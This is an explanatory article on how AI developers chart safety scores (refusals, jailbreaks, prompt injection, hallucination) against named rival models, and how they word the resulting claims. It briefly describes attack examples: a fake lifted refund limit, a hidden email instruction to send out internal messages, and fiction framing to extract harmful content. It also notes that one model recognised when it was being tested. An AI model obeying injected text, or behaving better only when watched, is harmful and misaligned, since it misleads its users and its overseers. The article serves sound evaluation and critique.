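# Safety comparison charts against named rivals in AI model launches

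## What safety charts in launch posts measure

A safety comparison chart shows a new AI model's score on a test of safe behaviour beside the scores of other companies' models. The models are large language models, like those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers usually publish these charts on the day they release the new model. Most are bar charts with a model's name under each bar. A named rival is another developer's model that the chart identifies by name and version.

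### From the system card to the launch post

A launch post is the web page that announces a model. It typically gives the price, results on tests of ability, praise from early customers and a few paragraphs on safety. A system card is a much longer technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests, which the developer publishes with the post or soon after it. Some developers call it a model card or a preparedness report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a card with every release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs past 190 pages.

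A safety chart in a launch post is normally a shortened version of what appears in the model's system card. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested several companies' models against a set of recorded attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gave the results in two charts, one covering attacks hidden in outside material and the other covering both those and attacks typed directly to the model. It also warned that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than the test suggested. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, had one chart of attack results, under the claim that Opus 4.5 was "harder to trick with prompt injection" than every competing frontier model. It left out the warning and referred readers to the card for the method.

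Launch posts omit some comparisons that developers publish elsewhere. The Opus 5 card compares the model with several rivals on a newer test of hidden instructions, but the text of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* mentions only other safety results. The absence of a chart in a post therefore does not mean that the developer ran no comparison.

### The four kinds of score

A refusal test measures a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. Higher is better. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 declined to help set up a hidden network of microphones in a workplace and explained that this was covert surveillance. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so careful testers also measure the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines, where lower is better. Declining to help someone read the results of a security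 test on their own network would be a false refusal. Names and definitions vary between developers. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", which also counts responses that redirect a request safely without declining it outright, so it can be higher than a strict refusal rate.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. The person who wanted the microphones might ask again, this time for a scene in a play whose characters explain the whole installation. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures on harmful requests clustered in similar cases, where the user presents the request as fiction or as a mock-up. The usual score is the attack success rate, and lower is better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because testers generally count the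 share of the attacker's *goals* that they achieve, not the share of individual messages that work. Testers also differ in how many messages they allow for each goal.

Prompt injection mostly concerns models that work as agents, with tools for reading mail, browsing the web or running code. In a direct injection, the attacker talks to the model and tries to override the rules of the business that deployed it, for example by telling a shop's assistant that the manager has just lifted the limit on refunds. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, but the Opus 4.5 card distinguishes them by aim, since an injection tries to get round a security policy or a permission and a jailbreak tries to extract harmful content. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that tries to divert it from the user's task. In Anthropic's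 example, an agent has to summarise an email whose hidden text tells it to send out recent internal messages. The user has done nothing unusual, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that they may never know anything happened.

A lower attack success rate is better for both direct and indirect injection, but the two are not equally hard to resist. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their own rules. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. A chart that pools the two gives a rate that depends partly on the proportion of each.

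A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. To provoke one, Anthropic asked how Karlyn Kohrs Campbell's framework of "feminist resonance" extends traditional rhetorical criticism. No such framework exists, so a model that describes it has hallucinated. More often, testers ask ordinary factual questions with known answers and mark each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, which means the model said it didn't know. The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false, so lower is better, but the formula differs between benchmarks. A more accurate model can still hallucinate more often. Anthropic found Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more prone to state falsehoods. This can happen when a model abstains less often, because it may then give more right answers and more wrong ones.

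### Attempts, attackers and safeguards

Charts of jailbreaks and prompt injections often show several bars for each model, with labels such as k=1, k=10 and k=100. Each bar gives the attack success rate at k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This rate can't fall as k grows, so models are comparable only at the same k. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) notes that even for the best bars in that model's launch chart, a single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about one time in three.

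The source of the attacks matters as much as their number. A static test runs the same fixed set of attacks against every model, which makes it the natural design for a chart. Gray Swan built one such set by selecting 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 competition, and anyone with access to it can run it against a new model right away. But a model may resist familiar attacks and still fail against a new one, and Anthropic warns in both cards that static tests can give "a false sense of security".

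In an adaptive test, the attacker revises each attempt according to how the model responds. This is closer to what a real adversary would do, but the attacks differ between models, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience. The line between adaptive and fixed tests isn't always clear. For its coding tests of Opus 5, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had refined its methods against earlier models. The card lists this under adaptive attackers and discloses the earlier practice, but an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might well have done better.

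A chart's results also depend on whether the attacks target the bare model or the deployed system, which adds the filters, monitors and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that users encounter. The difference between the two can be larger than the difference between models. When Anthropic tested its extension for the Chrome browser, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the bare Opus 4.5 and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8% and 1.9%. Opus did better in both conditions, but a chart comparing bare Opus with safeguarded Sonnet would have ranked them in the wrong order.

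Safeguards can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Adding the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app raised Opus 5's harmless response rate from 96.34% to 98.54%, but it also raised the false refusal rate from 0.09% to 0.47%. Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time monitoring it uses in production, so even with the system prompt, the model had only some of its usual safeguards.

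### The five choices behind every bar

It is tempting to read a bar as a property of the model, like its price. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this is a mistake. A measured rate of harm depends on the model, the procedure for provoking harm, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the testers have in mind and the way they sample, and a change in any of the last four changes the number while the model stays the same. In a launch chart, somebody has made five choices before any bar appears:

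1. The rival: which other developers' models are in the chart, and so which are missing. A model can come first among those shown without coming first among those on sale.
2. The version: which of a rival's models stands for the company. On Anthropic's 2026 test of indirect injection, the attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0% of the time against the most capable variant of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two.
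3. The settings: the safeguards, the system prompt and the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The effect of extra reasoning is hard to guess in advance. Switching it on made Opus 4.8 more resistant to injection in coding tests (7.03% of attempts succeeded, against 17.44% without it) and less resistant in browser tests (31.5% against 17.8%).
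4. The metric: the kind of score, the value of k and the unit of counting. In the coding tests of Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The same run broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once.
5. The grader: the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Anthropic used Claude models to mark the factual questions for Opus 4.5.

Grading errors can make one system look safer than another when the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each fail on exactly half of all attacks, and a grader judges each system's answers with 80% accuracy. If the grader tends to miss real failures in one system and count safe answers as failures in the other, the measured failure rates come out at 46% and 60%. They also cite researchers who found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their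 automated graders often marked as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

### Evidence from an interested party

The developer selling the model normally makes these choices. Anthropic introduces its Opus 4.5 injection chart by saying that customers want assurance that the model can withstand malicious attacks, and the chart is meant to provide that assurance. Anthropic states in both of its cards that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

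None of this requires bad faith. Each of the five choices usually has more than one defensible answer, and a company that sees the results before publishing them will find it easy to prefer the one that flatters its product. For example, by 2026 Anthropic had retired the test behind the Opus 4.5 chart, saying that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and that it no longer separated good models. That is a sound reason to drop a test, but it also means that one of the companies being compared helped decide how to compare them. Gray Swan, two government institutes and other model developers helped to build the replacement.

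These charts are worth reading mainly because the models do differ, and a reasonably run test can detect the differences. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, people made 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparisons if the rates estimate the same quantity for each model and the test measures that quantity properly. A launch chart can meet both conditions, and a good card lets readers check whether it does.

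Disclosing unequal test conditions can even strengthen a result if they put the developer's own model at a disadvantage. In the Opus 5 comparison, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals through their public services, which may have included some. The attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against the most resistant rival. Additional safeguards can't explain Opus 5's lower rate, though other factors might.

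How much a good score proves also depends on how common the failure is, as Kaur's calculation shows. If a model gets through 520 harmful prompts without giving a harmful answer, that result is about fourteen times less likely with a true failure rate of 1% than with one of 0.5%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps distinguish between those two. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and that the grader's verdicts are correct. A few hundred prompts can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures, but for rare and catastrophic ones, an unsafe model is nearly as likely as a safe one to get a perfect score.

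## Which developers have charted their models against named rivals, and what they claimed

Anthropic and Meta have published most of the safety comparisons with named rivals at model launches since late 2025. Most of these comparisons are in a system card or safety report, and few are in the launch post.

### Early charts from Meta

Meta published such a comparison as early as July 2023, in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied its models of that name. Human raters judged responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. A bar chart near the front showed how often Meta's models broke the safety guidelines compared with ChatGPT, Google's PaLM and three open models, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. In a caption more candid than those on most later charts, Meta warned that the raters' content standards were probably biased towards its own models.

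A year later Meta was more guarded about naming rivals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) labels them "Comp. 1", "Comp. 2" and "Comp. 3" in its charts of violation rates and false refusal rates. The same paper names competitors in its capability tables and in a prompt injection chart, where Llama 3 did worse on average than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro and better than the Mixtral models, so Meta did not hide names everywhere it lost. Still, the anonymous charts are nearly useless as evidence about the rivals, because nobody can rerun the tests on unidentified models.

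### The charts since November 2025

In November 2025, xAI, Google and Anthropic released models within about a week of one another, and each made a different sort of claim. xAI announced that Grok 4.1 hallucinated much less than an earlier Grok model, and included no rival in that comparison. Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro listed the model's score on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, beside the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Google presented the score as a result on factual accuracy, among its results on ability. The score is relevant to hallucination, but citing it as a hallucination rate would misstate Google's claim.

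Only Anthropic's chart for Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly about safety. It compared the model with two rivals, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to a report on the launch by The Decoder, a technology news site.

The next comparisons came in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to a limited group of organisations. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that card, describes a chart of 14 models on a Gray Swan benchmark, in which Google's Gemini models were the most vulnerable. The notes give two different single-attempt rates for Mythos Preview, so they can help readers find the chart but can't replace it.

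Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, the next day. The safety section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) names no rivals. Its only comparison with other models is unflattering. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

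The full comparison is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 20 days after the post. Its 24-row scorecard of safety and behaviour compares the model with three rivals (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) on refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual questions and other measures. Muse Spark comes first or joint first in nine rows and last in five. Meta printed the best score in each row in bold, including where a rival scored best.

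Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) compares the next version with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and, again, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model leads or ties in about half of 20 rows. Seven of the earlier tests are missing from the new scorecard, but Muse Spark had been first or joint first on five of them, so there is no sign that Meta dropped the tests it used to lose.

The two scorecards can't be combined, however. On StrongREJECT v2, a jailbreak test that appears in both, the original Muse Spark's attack success rate is 44.6% in the April report and 25.2% in the July one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 81.7% and 51.0%. Since the models have the same names in both reports, the most likely explanation for such large falls is a change in the test or in how Meta ran it. Putting Muse Spark's April figure beside its rivals' July figures would make it look far worse than it does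 in Meta's July table.

In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is open to selected organisations. The launch post includes other companies' models in its table of abilities, but its graphs of jailbreak resistance and misaligned behaviour use earlier Claude models for comparison. Anthropic makes a wider claim in the card, reporting that Mythos 5 had the best result "yet seen" on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, with the comparison on indirect injection in its card.

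The most recent case is Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026. Its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in a table of 14 benchmarks. All of the benchmarks test ability, and the table gives no refusal, jailbreak, prompt-injection or hallucination scores. The page refers readers to the system card for safety results, and the launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has its own section on safety and alignment.

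The table below lists the comparisons in order of date. "Card" includes safety reports and the papers that accompanied the Llama models.

| Model | Date | Rivals include | Score | Test run or built by | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | ChatGPT, PaLM, Falcon, MPT, Vicuna | Safety violations | Meta, with human raters | Card |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Three anonymous rivals | Violations and false refusals | Meta | Card |
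| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral | Prompt injection | Meta | Card |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 | Factual accuracy | Google | Post and card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro | Prompt injection | Gray Swan | Post and card |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Several Gemini models | Prompt injection | Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute | Card |
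| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual questions | Mostly Meta; Gray Swan for one injection test | Card |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Mostly Meta; Gray Swan for one injection test | Card |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Muse Spark, GPT 5.5, three GPT 5.6 models | Indirect prompt injection | Gray Swan and partners | Card |

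xAI advertised Grok 4.20, released in 2026, as having the lowest hallucination rate on the market. That claim appears to rest on a public ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and not on a comparison that xAI ran. This works partly in xAI's favour, since it didn't choose the questions or mark the answers. But it did choose which ranking to quote and when, and a leaderboard changes whenever its owner adds a model.

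### Comparisons with a developer's own earlier models

Many safety results in launch documents include no comparison with a rival. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave one prompt-injection figure, a robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.4's 0.998. According to an earlier VentureBeat article, Google called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" in its model card and reported improvements over older Gemini models, but gave no absolute attack success rates.

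Anthropic, too, compares its own models with each other, and some of its most detailed evidence is of this type. To test Opus 4.8, professional attackers tried to hijack the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. The results that VentureBeat reproduces cover only Claude models: without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. A buyer can learn a lot from these figures about whether to upgrade, but they include no rival models and so don't help with a decision to switch developers.

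Comparing a model with its predecessor has advantages, though. The developer has full access to both models and can give them the same safeguards and settings, which it often can't do for a competitor's. The comparison also shows when a model has become less safe. GPT-5.5's score is lower than GPT-5.4's. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.8 card that the model did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests of prompt injection. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. A chart of rivals might not show any of these declines, since a model can get worse and still score better than its competitors.

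Developers seldom say why they left out a particular rival, but Meta has done so. It omitted Claude Opus 4.6 from most rows on chemical and biological ability because the model refused too many questions for its score to be meaningful. For a test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), Meta compared Muse Spark only with DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. It explained that closed models refused too often with their providers' safeguards in place. Both tests measure dangerous abilities, which refusals can hide. Frequent refusals wouldn't justify leaving a rival out of a test that measures how often models refuse.

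Some developers also compare themselves with rivals but do not publish the numbers. Meta tested its consumer assistant, Meta AI, against its content policies in many languages and risk categories, and based its internal thresholds partly on what it calls "competitive benchmark systems". The April report has no quantitative results from this work.

### How well the wording fits the data

The broadest claim in the inventory is in the Opus 4.5 post, where Anthropic called the model harder to trick with prompt injection "than any other frontier model in the industry". The chart below that sentence includes two rival models, and supports only the narrower claim that Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on Gray Swan's set of attacks.

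Anthropic didn't define "frontier" in the post, so how much this matters depends on which developers the word includes. The chart more or less covers the leading models from OpenAI and Google, but it has no evidence about xAI, Meta or the leading Chinese developers. The claim may well have been true of all of them in November 2025, but Anthropic didn't show that in the post.

In the same post, Anthropic is more careful about alignment, which is roughly how well a model's general behaviour matches what its developer intends. It called Opus 4.5 its own most robustly aligned model and, "we suspect", the best-aligned frontier model from any developer. The first claim is a finding, since Anthropic can test its own models as thoroughly as it likes, while "we suspect" marks the second as an opinion. The sentence on prompt injection would have been better with a similar hedge, or with the two rivals'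 names in place of "any other frontier model".

By July 2026, Anthropic's wording made it clearer what the company had tested. The Opus 5 card calls the model the most robust "evaluated" and limits the comparison with other companies' models to "this benchmark". It also correctly states that the attacker's success rate against Muse Spark was more than eight times the rate against Opus 5.

Claims about "any model tested" are harder to judge when the list of models is missing. In the summary of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model cooperates with misuse "less than any other model we tested". The sentence before it mentions only Claude models, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether the claim extends to rivals. Similarly, in the Fable 5 post, Anthropic cites an unnamed external partner that found the model's safeguards against harmful cyber requests "the most robust of any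 model tested". The post names only Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. This comparison shouldn't count for much, because the tester is unnamed and the list of models is incomplete. The partner's other finding doesn't depend on a comparison with rivals. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

Record claims also go out of date. Mythos 5's result was the best "yet seen" in June. In July, Opus 5 had a lower rate than Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, at 2.0% against 2.6%. By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as "our most robust model to date" on that benchmark, a claim about Claude models only.

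Meta's claims mostly match its tables and differ only in emphasis. In its April report, Meta described Muse Spark as "leading all peer models" in refusing requests about biological and chemical weapons, and the model does lead in both rows of the scorecard. According to a note under the table, Meta ran the refusal tests on its own deployed system but reached the rivals through their developer interfaces, so Meta's extra safeguards may account for part of the lead.

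The report's abstract understates Muse Spark's vulnerability to prompt injection. Meta writes there that "like many peer models" Muse Spark is susceptible to such attacks, but the report's data show it was much more susceptible than its peers. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of hidden instructions, single attempts succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and 3.0% against the next most vulnerable model in the table. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the figures were 6.7% and 1.2%. A few pages later, Meta gives a fair account that the abstract leaves out. It concedes that the model is more sensitive to injection than the others Gray Swan evaluated, and explains that most of the attacks in that section required access to outside tools that Muse Spark didn't yet have in its product.

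In a smaller example from the July report, Meta writes that Muse Spark 1.1 resists requests for harmful actions while wrongly refusing fewer harmless ones than "peer models such as GPT-5.5". On the scorecard, Muse Spark did refuse fewer harmless tasks (16.5%) than GPT-5.5 (21.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (37.5%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 5.7%. Gemini also complied with about a fifth of the harmful tasks, so Meta could have named it and still made a good case.

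### How the press repeated the claims

Coverage of these launches changed the claims in small ways, usually by loosening them. AINews quoted the Opus 4.5 alignment claim as "likely the best-aligned frontier model by any developer", where the original post has "we suspect" instead of "likely". The change is slight, but it makes a declared guess sound like a calculated estimate.

The Decoder did better with the prompt-injection chart. It named the firm behind the test, reported that an attacker given 100 attempts had a 63% chance of breaking through, and mentioned both Opus 4.5's lead and its continued weakness in the headline. But it wrote that Opus 4.5 outperformed "models like" Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which suggests a larger group of rivals, when Anthropic's chart included only those two.

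The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) introduced the Opus 5 comparison in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* with "The chart is interesting" and quoted Anthropic's account of it at length. The quotation kept the limits on the claim, including the words "on this benchmark", but the headline has no such limit, and the post included no check of the numbers. The Decoder went further, suggesting in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. That suggestion rests on a separate result from the chart of rivals, a zero success rate that the article explains holds only with additional defences switched on in products such as Claude Cowork.

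Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta "did not say" how Muse Spark 1.1 compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's most recent releases. This is strictly true of the safety scorecard, because Fortune meant models such as GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, and Meta had used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that Meta had published no comparison with either company, when its report of the same date has a 20-row table of such comparisons.

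### Checking press tables of who discloses what

After the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat published a table comparing disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found that only Anthropic gave attack success rates for each setting in which the model works, showed how they rose with repeated attempts and reported them with safeguards on and off. VentureBeat added Meta in a second table after the release of Opus 4.8 in May, and reached much the same conclusion about the other three.

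The article's entry for Meta is wrong. It states that Meta "shipped no closed-model card at all" and credits the company only with tests of LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for its open models. But the Muse Spark report, which covers a closed model, is dated April, a month before the Opus 4.8 card that the article discusses in detail. The report gives rates for prompt injection on AgentDojo and on Gray Swan's benchmark, and a comparison on hidden instructions in research tasks. Meta was then offering outside developers only a private preview of Muse Spark, so few of the security teams the article was written for could have bought the model. That would be a reason to leave Muse Spark out of a buyer's guide, but not to say that Meta had released no card for a closed model.

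The error also affects the article's larger argument, that the four companies' disclosures "do not add up to a comparison". Meta's scorecard does compare them, using one model from each company on the same two injection benchmarks. The models it tested were slightly older than some of those in the article, and Meta had an interest in the result, though its own model, Muse Spark, came last on both benchmarks. VentureBeat draws its conclusion from OpenAI's score of 0.963 and Anthropic's rate of 31.5%, and it is right that those two figures can't be compared, because they come from different tests with different attackers.

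VentureBeat's table lists no prompt-injection rate for Google, but Meta's report gives two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Single attempts succeeded 3.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 1.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark. A competitor's report may be the best place to find a rate when a developer doesn't publish its own.

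## Checking which rival models were included and how recent they were

AI companies replace their leading models every few months and sometimes within weeks, so a launch chart can easily compare a new model with rivals that their makers have already replaced. Release dates are public, so this is one of the easiest parts of a chart to check. A reader doing this can also see which developers the chart omits.

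### How to date a chart

1. Note the date of the model's launch and the date of the document that contains the chart. They can be weeks apart. If the developer says when it ran the tests, note that too.
2. For each leading developer, including any that aren't in the chart, list the public releases up to the chart's date.
3. Mark the newest release that is comparable with the new model.
4. Count the days from that release to the chart's date. This is the release gap, and it is zero if the chart includes the model.
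5. If the chart uses an older model, count the days since its developer first replaced it. This is the time superseded.

The release gap shows whether the developer had time to test the newest rival model, while the time superseded shows how out of date the comparison is. If a rival company releases upgrades in April and late May, a chart from early June that still uses its February model has a release gap of only a few days, even though that model has been out of date since April.

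A company's own announcement is the best source for a model's release date. Trackers are quicker to use, and AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a table of scores on one hard test of knowledge, gives a release date for each model. But it labels some entries "inferred alias", meaning that the compilers guessed which release a name referred to, so important dates need a second source. Preview releases also need a consistent rule. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, but developers could use it and rivals included it in their charts, so it makes sense to count from the preview date.

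The same check applies to the developer's own model in the chart. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. The released version did not perform as well.

### Choosing the comparable model

A rival's newest release is often not the right one to compare, because most developers sell several sizes of model at once. Anthropic has Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of price, and added the more expensive Fable in June 2026. Google has Flash and Pro. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026, twelve days after Opus 4.6, but a chart from that spring that used Opus 4.6 was still up to date, because Sonnet is the smaller model.

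Price can help check whether models belong to the same tier, but it is a poor way to define the tier. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were each their developer's main high-end model for general use, so most buyers would have been choosing among them, yet their prices differed widely. When Opus 4.5 came out, Willison listed its price as $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 and $10, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $2 and $12 for most requests. On price alone, GPT-5.1 would have been compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 and $5. Prices also change within a tier. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 at its release in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic launched its successor ten weeks later at $8 and $40.

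A better method is to match models by their position in each company's range and then check whether the price difference could explain the result. It couldn't for Opus 4.5, because the launch chart also included Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, which did slightly better than GPT-5.1 despite costing less. Attacks on Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8.3% of the time with one attempt, 51.1% with ten and 85.6% with a hundred, compared with 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8% for GPT-5.1.

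Several companies sell a slow, expensive reasoning mode that works on a problem for much longer, and models in such a mode should be compared with each other. Meta's Muse Spark Contemplating, for example, has several copies of the model work on a problem together. According to Kahn, Meta said at Muse Spark's launch that this mode would let it compete with modes "such as Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro". Muse Spark's safety report compares it with neither, using the ordinary GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead, so the mismatch in mode may matter as much as any mismatch in date.

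A column's label may not match the model behind every score in it. In the scorecard of its April report, Meta has a single column for GPT-5.4, but in the written summary it attributes the result on one jailbreak test, FORTRESS, to "GPT-5.4 Pro". Either the summary contains an error or the FORTRESS score in that column came from a more expensive product.

Some comparisons don't name the rival models, so readers can't tell whether they were current. In three tests of how much a model could help with chemical and biological attacks, Meta compares Muse Spark with "OSSModel A", "B" and "C". It presumably hides the names to avoid showing attackers which freely downloadable model would help them most, which is a good reason.

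### The dates behind five charts

The table applies the two counts to four of the charts, with a separate line for Muse Spark's launch. It covers only rivals whose newest comparable model is reasonably clear. The fifth chart, for Fable 5.1, needs to be handled differently and comes after the table.

| Chart | Model charted | Newest comparable model | Release gap (days) | Time superseded (days) | Likeliest reason |
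|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 0 | 0 | |
| Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November, if a coding model counts | 5 | 5 | No developer access yet |
| Opus 4.5 | No xAI model | Grok 4.1, 17 November | 7 | Not applicable | None given |
| Muse Spark launch, 8 April 2026 | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same three | 0 | 0 | |
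| Muse Spark report, 28 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 5 | 5 | Tests finished before release |
| Muse Spark report | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, 16 April | 12 | 12 | Tests finished before release |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, 3 June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 41 | 41 | Scores reused from April |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8, 28 May | 6 | 48 | Scores reused from April |
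| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Three GPT-5.6 models | The same three | 0 | 0 | |
| Opus 5 | "Muse Spark" | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | 15, or 0 if this is version 1.1 | 15 or 0 | Version unclear |

**Opus 4.5.** Anthropic deserves credit for including a Google model that was six days old, when it could easily have used the previous Gemini and said the new one had come too late. The missing OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was five days old and specialised in coding. *Claude Opus 4.5 Launch* (2025), a news report, gives Codex-Max's score on a coding benchmark (77.9%) alongside those of Opus 4.5 (80.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro (76.2%). This doesn't show that Anthropic could have included it in the safety chart, because anyone can copy a coding score from a rival's announcement, but getting a prompt-injection score requires running the model. OpenAI had at first released Codex-Max only inside its own coding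 tool, with access for outside developers to follow.

The absence of xAI is harder to explain. Grok 4.1 was only a week old, but AI Stats dates xAI's earlier Grok 4 Heavy to 10 July 2025, 137 days before the chart. If six days were enough to test Gemini 3 Pro, there was time to test some version of Grok. Anthropic may not have regarded xAI as a main competitor. Its written account of the Opus 5 results, eight months later, doesn't mention an xAI model either, so the omission looks more like a consistent choice of rivals than a reaction to one result.

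When Meta launched **Muse Spark** on 8 April, the three rival models Meta compared it with were all current. GPT-5.4 was 34 days old, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 48 and Opus 4.6 was 62. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview the day before, but its release was limited, so Meta could hardly have been expected to test it.

Meta published the full safety report on 28 April, when two of the three rivals already had successors. Meta describes the report as a record of its evaluation before deployment, which means that the main tests came before the launch on 8 April. The benchmark results Meta published at launch support this, because according to Kahn they used the same three rivals. Meta had therefore chosen the rivals before either successor existed, and gaps of 5 and 12 days are no sign of selection. However, Meta had nearly three weeks to add a note that two of the models in the table were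 about to go out of date, or already had.

The staleness is more serious for **Muse Spark Contemplating**. Opus 4.6 had been out of date since mid-April, when Opus 4.7 appeared, and GPT-5.4 had been out of date for almost six weeks when Meta's report came out. The gap with Opus 4.8 alone would not be a fair objection, because VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* dates that model's system card to 28 May, only six days before Meta's report.

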